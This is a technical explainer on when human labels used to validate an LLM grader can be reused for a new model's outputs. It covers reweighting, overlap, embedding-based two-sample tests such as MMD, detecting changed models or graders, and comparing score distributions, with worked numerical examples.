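| Explanation | Share of old answers | Share of new answers | Weight | Share right | Grader's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 1/3 | 35% | 36% |
| Brief | 20% | 20% | 1 | 60% | 62.5% |
| Full | 20% | 60% | 3 | 85% | 92% |

These figures reproduce the old accuracy of 50 percent and pass rate of 52.5 percent, so the grader passed 2.5 points too many of the old answers. With the weights, the old labels give an excess of

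0.60 × 1/3 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 × 2.5 + 0.20 × 3 × 7 = 4.9 points

Subtracting this from the new pass rate of 74.9 percent gives 70 percent, the model's true accuracy. The grader only seemed to change in leniency because the mix of answers had changed, and the evaluator could correct for that without new human labels.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it relies heavily on the few old answers with full explanations. A common approximation divides the number of labels by the average squared weight, which is about 2.07 here. By that measure, 200 old labels give about as much precision as 97 unweighted ones.

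Now suppose the old models never wrote full explanations. Computing the weight for that group would require dividing by zero, and the old labels would give no information about 60 percent of the new answers. The other two groups contribute 19 points of accuracy, so the total could be anywhere from 19 to 79 percent. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) derives this kind of range for the general case. In one of its numerical examples, the old labels covered only four fifths of the new outputs, so the success rate could be anywhere from 0.445 to 0.645. The actual rate was 0.525, but extrapolating from the short outputs, which the labels did cover, gave 0.431, which is below that range.

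A conditional shift is worse because it changes none of the numbers the evaluator can see. If only 75 percent of the new model's fully explained answers were right, and the grader still passed 92 percent of them, the true accuracy would be 64 percent, but reweighting would still give 70 percent.

### More features help one condition and hurt the other

The evaluator chooses which features to use, and a choice that makes one of the two conditions easier to meet tends to make the other harder. Using only the grader's verdict practically guarantees overlap but leaves the most room for a conditional shift. Using the full text leaves the least room for such a shift, but almost no answer from the new model appears word for word in the old set, so the overlap condition is not met.

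D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, describe the same tension in studies that compare treated and untreated patients. They also give a way to check for overlap, which needs no human labels when applied to old and new model outputs. If the two sets are pooled and the probability that an output with given features is new is always between 10 and 90 percent, no classifier can tell the sets apart with more than 90 percent accuracy. So a classifier that almost perfectly sorts examples it wasn't trained on is evidence that some kinds of output occur almost entirely in one set.

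Even a modest number of features can require many old labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks, and sorted their runs into 48 groups by length, type of task and number of tool calls. They counted a group as covered if it had at least five labeled successes and five labeled failures. The covered groups held only 21 percent of the new agent's runs with 600 labels and about 80 percent with 4,800. Even with 4,800 labels, the average error of the group-by-group correction was 7.7 points.

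Good overlap doesn't guarantee stable errors either. Li (2026) tested this in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* with 35 coding agents that had attempted the same 250 software problems. The agents used the same basic software with different models or settings. Automated tests determined which fixes worked, and three language models graded the fixes without seeing the test results. Li compared fixes to the same problem that had the same test result. In the typical comparison between two versions of an agent, 99.8 percent of the fixes had a counterpart from some other agent.

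All three graders' errors depended on which agent wrote the fix, not only on the problem and whether the fix worked. They passed more of the failed fixes from stronger agents. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and how readily graders passed its failed fixes averaged 0.82. The pattern held for eight agents built on different software, though on the same problems. When Li corrected each new version's pass rate using the graders' error rates on the previous version, the average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

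Automated tests also make mistakes, so some of the "failed" fixes may have been fine. Still, this is close to the situation evaluators face, and it is evidence against assuming that matching on the task is enough. A better set of features would have to describe the fixes themselves.

### What 1,176 transfers showed

Afrin and Shihab also tested how well various signals work in practice. They had 13 language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade answers to 40 questions in each of eight areas, such as math, coding, summarization and reading comprehension. Each grader rated the probability that an answer was correct. They then fitted a calibration map in one area, applied it in another and measured how far its predictions were from the labels. With 56 ordered pairs of areas, the 13 graders gave 728 transfers. Eight of the graders repeated their 448 transfers with answers from a second model,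 bringing the total to 1,176.

The study tested transfer only between kinds of task, not between answering models. Moving from math problems to summaries is probably a bigger change than moving from one model's summaries to the next model's. The study also had no human labels. Correctness was determined by rules such as matching the answer key or running unit tests, and a small language model settled borderline cases in two of the areas. Both answering models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 12 of the 13 graders had 9 billion or fewer. The study is therefore better evidence about how these methods can fail than about how often they would fail for an evaluator with a new frontier model.

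**The accuracy gap was a weak predictor.** For the main eight graders, its correlation with the change in prediction error from a standard two-parameter map was 0.25 (95 percent interval −0.09 to 0.55). With the second answering model, it was 0.09. Using the same labels to measure both the gap and the outcome, an easy mistake when testing a signal on past data, would have inflated the correlation to 0.44.

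**The distance between score distributions, which needs no labels for the new task, was uninformative.** In a regression that included the other signals, its estimated effect was slightly negative, and zero was well inside the interval. The only signal that remained predictive with both answering models was the grader's measured error on 16 labeled examples from the new task.

**Reweighting did not change the maps' average error.** A classifier could typically tell the old and new tasks apart perfectly, so there was no overlap for reweighting to use. The usual warning sign is a low *effective sample size*, which falls when a few examples carry most of the weight, but here it was typically 23.9 out of a possible 24. The old examples probably all looked about equally unlike the new ones, so they got about the same weight. Landesberg and Narayan warn that a high effective sample size shows that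 no small group of examples dominates, but not that the old data covers the outputs the new model tends to produce.

The method worked in a simulation where both conditions held. Reweighting reduced the squared prediction error from 0.324 to 0.256, about as well as the true weights did. In a simulation with only a conditional shift, even the true weights didn't help.

These weights were calculated from the text of the questions. They would be useless for a new model that answers the same questions as the old models, because every weight would be 1. The evaluator would have to use features of the answers instead, for instance by comparing their embeddings.

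**A formal guarantee needed too many labels.** Afrin and Shihab turned the accuracy-gap bound into a test that can reject a map but can't approve one. It rejects a map only when the bound shows that the map's calibration error exceeds a tolerance, here 0.10. The test never wrongly rejected a map. But in simulations with 1,024 labels from each task, it rejected only 13 percent of the maps that were over the tolerance, and with 256 or fewer it rejected none.

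The same labels helped more when the researchers used them to fit a new map. A one-parameter map fitted to 16 labels from the new task gave worse predictions than the raw scores in 9 percent of transfers, compared with 34 percent for the two-parameter map from the old task. Part of that improvement comes from the simpler map, since a one-parameter map from the old task did so in 13 percent of transfers. The benefit of the new labels is clearer with two-parameter maps, where they reduced this rate from 34 to 12 percent.

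### When a quiet signal counts as evidence

A signal that stays below its threshold is evidence for reuse only to the extent that it would have crossed the threshold if the labels had failed. For a comparison of old and new outputs, this takes three assumptions:

1. The old labeled outputs cover every kind of output that the new model writes in any quantity.
2. Outputs that look alike to the signal get the same human labels and grader scores as before, at least on average and within the tolerance.
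3. The signal has enough data to detect a change in the mix of outputs that would push the error past the tolerance.

The evaluator can check the first and third without new labels, by testing for overlap and calculating statistical power. Unlabeled data can't confirm the second, as the two-world proof shows, so the evaluator has to defend it in some other way.

Knowing how the new model differs from the old ones helps to judge whether the assumption holds. It is more believable for a minor update that keeps the same style of answers than for a model that its developer trained against the same grader or a similar one. It also helps to choose features that capture the grader's known weaknesses. If the grader favors long answers and visible reasoning, for example, the features should include length and visible reasoning.

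A second defense relies on a pattern found in social science. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) examined 680 studies in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same experiments. Reweighting participants by traits such as age and education didn't fully account for the differences between sites. But on a standardized scale, the conditional shift, meaning the change in results among people with the same observed traits, was often no larger than the shift in those traits. If the same were true of AI outputs, a small output shift would suggest a small conditional shift.

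That condition may well not hold. Jin and colleagues limit their finding to settings where people try to keep everything the same and differences arise from many small accidents. Developers change their models on purpose, sometimes in directions that graders reward. The pattern is therefore a hypothesis to test on past models before anyone relies on it.

The most direct defense is a backtest. The evaluator treats each earlier model in the validation set as if it were new, hides its human labels, runs the signal, and then uses the labels to check whether reuse would have worked. This requires no new labeling, as long as there is a record of which model wrote each output.

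*Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar backtest of a method that ranks a new model without human votes on it. The method assumes that each grader's biases depend on observed features of the answers in the same way for old and new models, and that the old models' answers cover the range of features in the new model's answers. The researchers left out each of 20 chatbots in turn. On average, the method placed the missing chatbot within about half a position of its rank by human votes, but its 95 percent intervals contained the human-based score for only 14 of the 20. Some of those misses may reflect uncertainty in the human scores, which the intervals did not include. Even so, the backtest supports the method's rough rankings much more than its margins of error.

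A backtest also shows how much more confident an evaluator should be in the old labels when the signal gives no warning. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks the labels are as likely to transfer as not. If the signal gave no warning for 80 percent of the past models where reuse worked and 20 percent of those where it failed, the lack of a warning raises the probability of transfer from 50 to 80 percent. If it gave no warning for 60 percent of the failures instead of 20 percent, the probability rises only to 57 percent.

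Few evaluators have enough past models to estimate these rates well. A signal that caught all five past failures could still have a true miss rate as high as 45 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

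## Comparing old and new outputs with two-sample tests on embeddings

An evaluator can look for an output shift by comparing the old and new answers. Raw text is awkward to compare, so the evaluator first turns each answer into an *embedding*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers used as coordinates. Developers train embedding models to place texts with similar meanings near one another, so a statistic can measure how far apart the two sets of answers are.

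The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the old and new models on the same prompts. With different prompts, the test would also pick up differences between the questions. The old side should include the answers that people labeled, because the labels describe only those.
2. Embed all the answers with the same embedding model.
3. Choose a statistic for the distance between the two sets of embeddings, and calculate it.
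4. Work out how large the statistic would be by chance. Shuffle the tags "old" and "new" among the answers to each prompt, recalculate the statistic, and repeat this 999 times. The p-value is the share of the 1,000 results, including the real one, that are at least as large as the real one.

For example, if 12 of the 999 shuffles match or exceed the real value, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013.

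Shuffling within each prompt matters because answers to different questions differ far more than two models' answers to the same question. A shuffle across all prompts could put most of the medical answers on one side and most of the legal ones on the other. The real comparison has no such imbalance, so a full shuffle overstates how much the two sides would differ by chance and makes real differences harder to detect.

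### Maximum mean discrepancy

A common choice of statistic is the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, turned into a family of statistical tests. It needs a *kernel*, a function k that gives a similarity score for any two outputs. The formula is

MMD² = average k(old, other old) + average k(new, other new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

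The first two averages measure how similar answers are within each set, and the last measures how similar answers are across the two sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, the terms cancel.

In the running example, the shares of answers with no, brief and full explanations were 60, 20 and 20 percent for the old models and 20, 20 and 60 percent for the new one. A simple kernel equals 1 for two answers of the same kind and 0 otherwise. Two random old answers are of the same kind with probability 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44, and so are two random new answers. For one old and one new answer, the probability is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28. MMD² is therefore 0.44 + 0.44 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.32, and MMD is about 0.57. With this kernel, MMD can range from 0 to 1.41.

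For real embeddings, the usual kernel is Gaussian, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two embeddings. It equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly it falls. A practical choice, used by Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, is to average four kernels with bandwidths of half, one, two and four times the median distance between embeddings. They compared incoming queries rather than outputs, because they were looking for users who try to copy a model by querying it, but the calculation is the same.

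Gretton and colleagues show that with a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Some cruder kernels lack this property. With a polynomial kernel of degree two, for instance, MMD is also zero when the distributions differ but have the same mean and variance. The Gaussian guarantee covers only the embeddings, so if the embedding model gives two different answers the same coordinates, no kernel can detect the difference.

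MMD also has a *witness function*, which is proportional to an output's average similarity to the old answers minus its average similarity to the new ones. The outputs with the lowest values are the most typical of the new model, and reading a few dozen of them is a quick way to find out what has changed.

### The classifier test

The alternative is to train a classifier to tell old answers from new ones, as described in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016). The evaluator labels every answer as old or new, shuffles them, and sets some aside. The classifier trains on the rest and then predicts the labels of those set aside. If the two models write alike, its accuracy should be close to 50 percent.

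With n test answers and no real difference between the old and new outputs, the classifier's accuracy has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). For 200 answers, that is 3.5 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 56 percent is significant at the 5 percent level. A classifier with a true accuracy of 60 percent would reach this threshold 89 percent of the time, according to Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula.

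These formulas assume that the test answers are independent. When both models answer the same prompts, the evaluator should put all the answers to a prompt in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the classifier may learn to label a topic "old" because it trained only on the old model's answer to that prompt, and then mislabel the new model's answer in the test set. Shuffling the old and new tags within each prompt and retraining the classifier after each shuffle gives a p-value that accounts for the pairing.

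In the running example, the best possible classifier labels answers with no explanation "old" and those with a full explanation "new", and chooses at random for those with a brief one. It is right 70 percent of the time. This accuracy is easier to interpret than an MMD of 0.57, and the classifier's probabilities also provide the density ratios for reweighting. But an accuracy near 50 percent can mean either that the old and new outputs are alike or that the classifier is poor.

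### What a distance implies about the grader's errors

Under one assumption, MMD limits how much the calibration map's error can change. Let r(x) be the mean residual of outputs with embedding x. If there is no conditional shift, r is the same function for old and new outputs, and the overall mean residual can change only because the mix of outputs changes:

change in mean residual = average of r over new outputs − average of r over old outputs

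Gretton and colleagues define MMD as the largest difference in averages that any function with a *norm* of at most 1 can produce. The norm, written ‖r‖, is a measure of how large a function is and how sharply it varies, in units that depend on the kernel. Dividing r by its own norm gives a function with norm 1, so

size of the change in mean residual ≤ MMD × ‖r‖

A map fitted on the old outputs has a mean residual of zero on them, so the right-hand side also limits the map's error on the new model. The same argument works for the Rogan-Gladen correction, with r replaced by the correction's error on each kind of output. The table gives both functions for the running example, in percentage points. A positive residual means the map's estimate is too low, and a positive error means the correction's estimate is too high.

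| Explanation | Old share | New share | Map's mean residual | Correction's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | −2.6 | −7.0 |
| Brief | 20% | 20% | +2.5 | +3.3 |
| Full | 20% | 60% | +5.3 | +17.7 |
| Average, old answers | | | 0 | 0 |
| Average, new answers | | | +3.2 | +9.9 |

With this kernel, the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared values, which is 6.4 points for the map and 19.3 for the correction. Multiplying by the MMD of 0.57 gives error limits of 3.6 and 10.9 points, a little above the actual errors of 3.2 and 9.9. With a tolerance of 5 points, the evaluator could reuse the map but not the error rates. The MMD is the same in both cases, so a threshold that is right for one use of the labels can be wrong for another.

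In practice, nobody knows the norm. It was easy to calculate in this example because the table gives the residual for every kind of answer. With real embeddings, r is a function of hundreds of coordinates, and the evaluator has perhaps a few hundred labels, each either "right" or "wrong". Many functions fit those labels equally well, and their norms can differ widely. The labels don't constrain r in regions where the old models wrote nothing. Some functions vary too sharply to have a finite norm for the chosen kernel.

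An evaluator can assume a maximum norm for r, perhaps based on residuals from past models, but any MMD threshold then depends on that assumption. Doubling the assumed norm halves the largest acceptable distance. Assuming nothing about r is worse, because the map's residuals could in principle range from −86 to +89 points. Since 40 percent of the answers have moved from one kind to another, the mean could then shift by as much as 70 points.

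The limit also fails if there is a conditional shift, which can change the map's error without changing the MMD.

### Detecting that a model has changed

Much of the research on comparing language models' outputs is meant instead to help customers check whether a company's API is really serving the model the company advertises. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem and use MMD to solve it. Their kernel works on the text itself, without embeddings. It counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word), and it compares only answers to the same prompt. The test needs several answers per prompt from each model because it also compares each model's answers with one another.

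In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against changes such as watermarking the text or storing the model's weights at lower precision. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. They found that 11 of the endpoints served a distribution that differed from that of the weights Meta had released.

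Later methods need less output from the model or detect smaller changes. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one API response per prompt, which it compares with many responses from a trusted copy of the model. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look at a single output token. They search for prompts where the two most likely tokens are almost tied, because even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. Their method detected many models that had received one step of extra training. Over 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, it found lasting changes at eight.

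Chauvin and colleagues say that change detection should trigger on any change, however small. Such tests can help check that the grader behind an API has not changed, but they are almost useless for deciding whether old labels transfer to a new model, because the evaluator already knows that the model has changed.

With enough answers, a two-sample test will nearly always find a significant difference between an old model and its successor, whether or not the labels transfer. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chat models, including ChatGPT and Claude. It correctly identified which model wrote a new answer 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Even when the task was to tell apart four sizes of the same Qwen model, accuracy was 59.8 percent, compared with 25 percent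 for guessing.

### Reference distances

The distance between the new and old outputs is therefore useful when compared with distances whose consequences are known. The smallest of these reference distances comes from rerunning the old model with new random seeds. Labels transfer between two runs of the same model, so this distance shows how much of the result is sampling noise. Sun and colleagues' results suggest how small it can be. When they changed only the method of sampling from one model, their classifier told pairs of methods apart with 50 to 60 percent accuracy.

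A backtest on pairs of earlier models that both have human labels is a more informative guide, because it shows at what distances reuse worked. Suppose two runs of the old model are 0.04 apart, and reuse worked for five earlier pairs, at distances from 0.15 to 0.45, and failed for two, at 0.40 and 0.70. A new model at 0.57 is further away than any pair for which reuse worked, which is a good reason to collect more labels. A new model at 0.42 would be in the range where reuse had mixed results. The evaluator needs separate lists of the distances at which reuse worked and failed for the calibration map and for the error rates.

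A short list gives only a rough threshold. Even if the labels transfer to the new model, its distance will exceed all five earlier ones one time in six, assuming each of the six is equally likely to be the largest. Reducing this false-alarm rate to 5 percent takes 19 successful pairs. Pairs that share a model aren't independent, so they count for less.

All the distances must come from the same prompts, the same number of answers, the same embedding model and the same kernel. The number of answers matters because the simplest estimate of MMD is biased upward, and a classifier becomes more accurate with more training data. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, accuracy leveled off only at about 10,000 training answers. A distance based on 200 answers therefore can't be compared with one based on 5,000.

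Gao and colleagues use distances between known models in a similar way. On one task, the MMD² (which they call MMD) between Meta's original Llama-3 8B and the version Perplexity served was 0.03. It was also 0.03 between Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which come from different companies. Some generations of GPT models were surprisingly far apart, so a shared family name doesn't guarantee a small distance.

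Comparison with harmless changes can also show that a statistic measures the wrong thing. *API-TAIL* (2026) studies how to detect providers that secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. Honest providers also differ in temperature, default instructions and other settings, so the researchers ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. They found the value that the statistic exceeded only 5 percent of the time in each configuration, then used the largest of these values as the threshold. With this threshold and 200 requests, adapted versions of the MMD and rank-based tests never detected a provider that replaced 10 percent of its short answers, because harmless changes in settings moved those statistics too much. The researchers' own statistic adjusts for a shift in the whole batch, then counts individual answers that still look odd. It caught the main substitute 33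 percent of the time for one model and 89 percent for another.

Evaluators may have the same problem. If harmless changes in style produce distances as large as those between models whose labels didn't transfer, no threshold will separate the two cases, and evaluators will need a different statistic or embedding.

### Choices that change the distance

#### The embedding model

Depending on the embedding model, the classifiers of Sun and colleagues were 90.5 to 97.1 percent accurate on the five chat models and 66.0 to 87.3 percent accurate on models without chat training. Evaluators should choose the embedding model before seeing the results, since trying several and reporting the most convenient one would make the p-value meaningless.

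Embeddings also poorly capture some of the differences that matter most. "Take 5 mg twice a day" and "Take 50 mg twice a day" may have nearly the same embedding, but a doctor would label them very differently. The same goes for a real reference and an invented one. A short distance between the embeddings of old and new outputs is therefore weak evidence that validation data transfers on tasks where small details decide whether an answer is right.

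#### Length and style

Differences in style can dominate the comparison. When Sun and colleagues told four models to write a single paragraph of at most 100 words, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 96.3 to 93.0 percent. With plain text, it was 91.4 percent. Shuffling the words in each answer also made little difference, which suggests that much of the signal comes from word choice.

If the grader ignores headings and bullet points, the evaluator can strip them out before embedding the answers. To check this, the evaluator can reformat old labeled answers in the new model's style and grade them again. As long as the content stays the same, the human labels still apply, and any change in the grader's error rates comes from the formatting.

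Testing simple features separately makes it easier to see what has changed. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) could tell OpenAI models apart by comparing texts on features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. With 20 features, about one would cross a 5 percent threshold by chance, so they use a standard correction that divides the threshold by the number of tests.

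#### The share of right answers

A better model produces more right answers. If right answers look different from wrong ones, this increases the distance between the old and new outputs even when the grader's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. An evaluator who wants to reuse the error rates would ideally compare old right answers with new right ones, and old wrong answers with new wrong ones, but this requires the missing labels. For the calibration map, the evaluator can make a similar comparison without labels, between the old and new answers that the grader passed and, separately, between those it failed. This removes any difference caused only by a change in the pass rate, which the map already accounts for.

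#### Sample size

Suppose a classifier tells old answers from new ones only 52 percent of the time. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives the test a 14 percent chance of detecting this difference with 200 test answers and a 99 percent chance with 10,000. The evaluator should therefore report the distance with a margin of error and treat the p-value as secondary.

#### New kinds of output

A distance between whole distributions can be small even when a small group of answers is very unusual. Suppose 95 percent of the new model's answers have the same mix as the old ones, and the other 5 percent are of a kind no old model wrote. With the simple kernel from earlier, MMD is only 0.06, about a tenth of its value in the running example. If that 5 percent are all wrong and the grader passes them all, the map overestimates the model's accuracy by 4.3 points, which is nearly the whole 5-point tolerance.

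Liu and colleagues measured how hard such groups are to detect. In batches of 1,500 queries, their MMD test caught 93.7 percent of the cases where a tenth of the queries came from an attacker, but only 59.0 percent where a twentieth did.

To look for new groups directly, the evaluator can sort all the embeddings into clusters and check whether any cluster has many new answers and few or no labeled old ones. The evaluator can also measure how far each new answer is from the nearest labeled answer to the same prompt, and compare these distances with those from a rerun of the old model. The grader may still be right about a cluster without old labels, but people should label some of those answers first.

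### Does embedding distance predict grader error?

A direct test would be to take many pairs of models, measure the distance between each pair's outputs, and check whether a grader's errors changed more for pairs that were further apart. The closest studies address only parts of this question.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used human labels to test graders that decide whether a response is harmful, and shows that their errors vary with the model being graded. On a balanced set, where guessing would be right half the time, one grader's accuracy on direct requests ranged from 45 percent for Llama-3.1-8B's responses to 58 percent for a Gemma model's. But the comparison doesn't relate these differences to a distance between the models' outputs.

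Gao and colleagues related distance to quality on a set of programming problems, where MMD² explained about 39 percent of the variation in the accuracy gap between pairs of endpoints. Some pairs were far apart but had similar accuracy, often because both endpoints failed nearly every problem in different ways. These results concern the models' accuracy and don't show whether MMD² predicts a grader's mistakes.

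Ehara (2026), in *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment*, used embeddings to predict which of a language model's ratings would disagree with a human's. Two language models acted as graders and rated the difficulty of 10,004 English sentences. For each grader, Ehara found the direction in embedding space that ran from its easy sentences to its hard ones, and flagged ratings that fitted this pattern badly as suspicious. Ehara then measured the probability that a rating on which the grader and a human disagreed was more suspicious than one on which they agreed, where 0.5 is chance. With the embedding model that did best overall, this probability ranged from 0.54 to 0.61 across the two graders and two human raters. A different way of calculating the direction gave results below 0.5. The method was more reliable for the most extreme cases. For one grader,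 all of the 20 most suspicious ratings disagreed with the human rater's.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict which questions a new version of a model would get wrong after the old version had answered them correctly. One of their signals was the distance between the two versions' internal representations of the same text. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, this signal never scored above 0.59 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. It was the most helpful signal on harder math problems for two pairs of versions, but no signal was the best for every task and update. The labels came from answer keys and code tests, so the study measures changes in the model's own errors.

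These results are too weak to justify skipping human labels when the embeddings look similar. Ehara's 20 most suspicious ratings suggest a more modest use for embeddings, which is choosing the new model's answers that people should read first. Evaluators also need a random sample of answers, because the error rate among the strangest outputs is a poor estimate of the overall error rate.

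## Comparing the grader's score distributions

Once the grader has marked the new model's answers, the evaluator can compare those scores with the ones it gave the old models. This requires no extra grading, but a difference can have several causes. The new model may be better or worse. Its answers may cause the grader to make different mistakes, as in the running example, where persuasive wrong answers passed more often. Or the grader itself may have changed, because its developer updated it or someone edited its prompt. A change in the grader is the easiest cause to rule out, so it makes sense to check for it first.

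### Checking that the grader is the same

The best precaution is to freeze the grader by keeping the same model version, prompt, sampling settings and code that extracts the score from its reply. An evaluator who runs a downloaded model can do all of this, but a company that serves a grader through an API may replace the model without telling anyone.

An *anchor set* of old answers with human labels and stored grader scores makes such a change visible. The grader scores these answers again when a new model arrives. Since the answers are the same, the grader has changed if the scores move by more than the usual noise. The validation set, or a random part of it, can serve as the anchor set.

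The noise can be large. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) drew ten ratings of each response from 12 graders, and at least one rating in five differed from the response's most frequent score. The evaluator should therefore grade the anchors twice at the start, to measure how much an unchanged grader's scores vary. Landesberg and Narayan also suggest comparing the grader's old and new rankings of the anchors, since its average score can stay the same while its ranking changes.

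Updates don't reliably make graders better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive sizes of the Qwen3 model and successive releases of MiniMax's M2 on four sets of human judgements. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size raised accuracy from 46 to 62 percent on one set. They found no significant difference in any of the nine comparisons between neighbouring MiniMax releases.

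Updating a grader can also leave it unable to tell most items apart. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. After the update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, 93 percent of the scores were the same, and 59 percent of the proposals in the top 30 percent changed. The new version still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, so someone reading its comments might not have noticed the problem. Its scores were also more lenient on average, but correcting for that would not have restored the lost distinctions. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 grader calls before any switch, which rejects the new version if more than half of its scores are the same. However, testing on specially chosen anchor proposals can exaggerate a shift. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma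 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but only 0.11 on the wider pool.

#### Telling a changed grader from a changed model

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studied anchors in continuous monitoring, where a grader scores a product's outputs as they arrive and a fall in the scores sets off an alarm. In the main setup, the grader re-scored one of 200 human-labeled anchors after every five new outputs. One statistical test checked for a fall in the quality of the new outputs, and a second checked the gap between the grader's anchor scores and the human labels. If the second test raised an alarm before the first, or within a set number of outputs after it, the method attributed the change to the grader.

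Li tested this method on assistant responses and on summaries, with 60 simulated streams for each condition. Li first replaced one Gemini model with a slightly more lenient one. The method detected the change in all 60 streams of responses and 50 of the 60 streams of summaries. It never attributed the change to the product, partly because its main alarm responded only to falling scores.

A stricter grading prompt was a harder test because it lowered most scores, as a worse product would. When the anchor alarm had up to 300 outputs to catch up, the method attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 streams of responses and in all 120 streams of summaries. The product had also become worse in half of these streams, but Li still counts that attribution as correct because the main alarm is unreliable once the grader has changed.

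The method needs many anchors. With only 50, re-marked a quarter as often, it wrongly attributed a large artificial change in the grader to the product in 98 of 120 streams of responses. With the full anchor set, it made this error in none of the same streams.

Li also tested a common alternative, which compares a rolling window of recent anchor scores with the baseline and repeats an ordinary 5 percent test after every new observation. When nothing had changed, it raised false alarms on 75 percent of the response streams and 67 percent of the summary streams, because the chance of a false alarm accumulates over hundreds of tests. Li's method, which accounts for repeated testing, raised a false anchor alarm on about 3 percent. An evaluator with a single new model can avoid the problem by re-marking all the anchors in one batch and testing once.

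#### What anchors can't show

Suppose the evaluator in the running example has the grader mark the 200 labeled answers again. The grader passes 90 of the 100 right answers and 15 of the 100 wrong ones, as before. It hasn't changed, but its specificity is still only 0.65 on the persuasive model's answers, compared with 0.85 on the labeled ones.

Li's method can attribute a change in scores to the grader or the product because changes to the product cannot affect the anchors. For the same reason, the anchors contain no information about the grader's errors on a new model's answers. They are old answers, and a grader can score them consistently while being misled by a feature of the new answers that no anchor has.

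### Measuring a shift in the scores

With the grader held constant, we can measure how far the scores have moved. Suppose the grader in the running example gives scores from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as a pass. The table compares the old models with two possible new ones. The first is right 70 percent of the time instead of 50, and the grader scores right and wrong answers as it did before. The second is like the old models but refuses 12 percent of the questions, and these refusals score 1 where the old models' answers would have scored 5.

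| | Old models | Better model | Model that refuses more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 1 | 20% | 12% | 32% |
| Score 2 | 15% | 11% | 15% |
| Score 3 | 12.5% | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| Score 4 | 25% | 31% | 25% |
| Score 5 | 27.5% | 36.5% | 15.5% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic | | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Wasserstein distance | | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Population stability index | | 0.100 | 0.125 |

The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic* is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Of the old answers, 47.5 percent scored 3 or less, compared with 32.5 percent of the better model's. No other cut-off gives a larger gap than these 15 points. The statistic does not measure how far individual scores move, so a refusal that lowers an answer's score from 5 to 1 counts no more than a drop from 4 to 3.

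The *Wasserstein distance* adds up the gaps at every cut-off, which gives the area between the two cumulative curves. It equals the average number of points by which scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. For the model that refuses more, 12 percent of the scores move by 4 points, so the distance is 0.48 points. This model is further from the old models than the better model is by the Wasserstein distance, but closer by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic.

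The *population stability index* comes from banking, where lenders use it to check whether their customers still resemble the ones on whom they built a credit-scoring model. If q is the old share of a score and p the new share, the index is

sum over all scores of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) cites a widely used rule of thumb under which an index below 0.1 means no substantial change and an index of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. The better model's index is 0.0999 before rounding, so an evaluator who followed the rule would conclude that the scores had not changed substantially, even though accuracy had risen by 20 points.

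The rule also ignores sample size. Under the chi-squared approximation that du Pisanie and colleagues describe, with five possible scores and 50 answers on each side, the index would exceed 0.25 by chance about 18 percent of the time. With 1,000 answers on each side, an index above about 0.02 would be significant at the 5 percent level.

Rare scores can also inflate the index. If 0.1 percent of old answers and 5 percent of new ones get a particular score, that score adds 0.19 to the index. If a score occurs only in the old answers or only in the new ones, the index is infinite. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) compares the index with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a related measure that can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, but is less sensitive to shifts.

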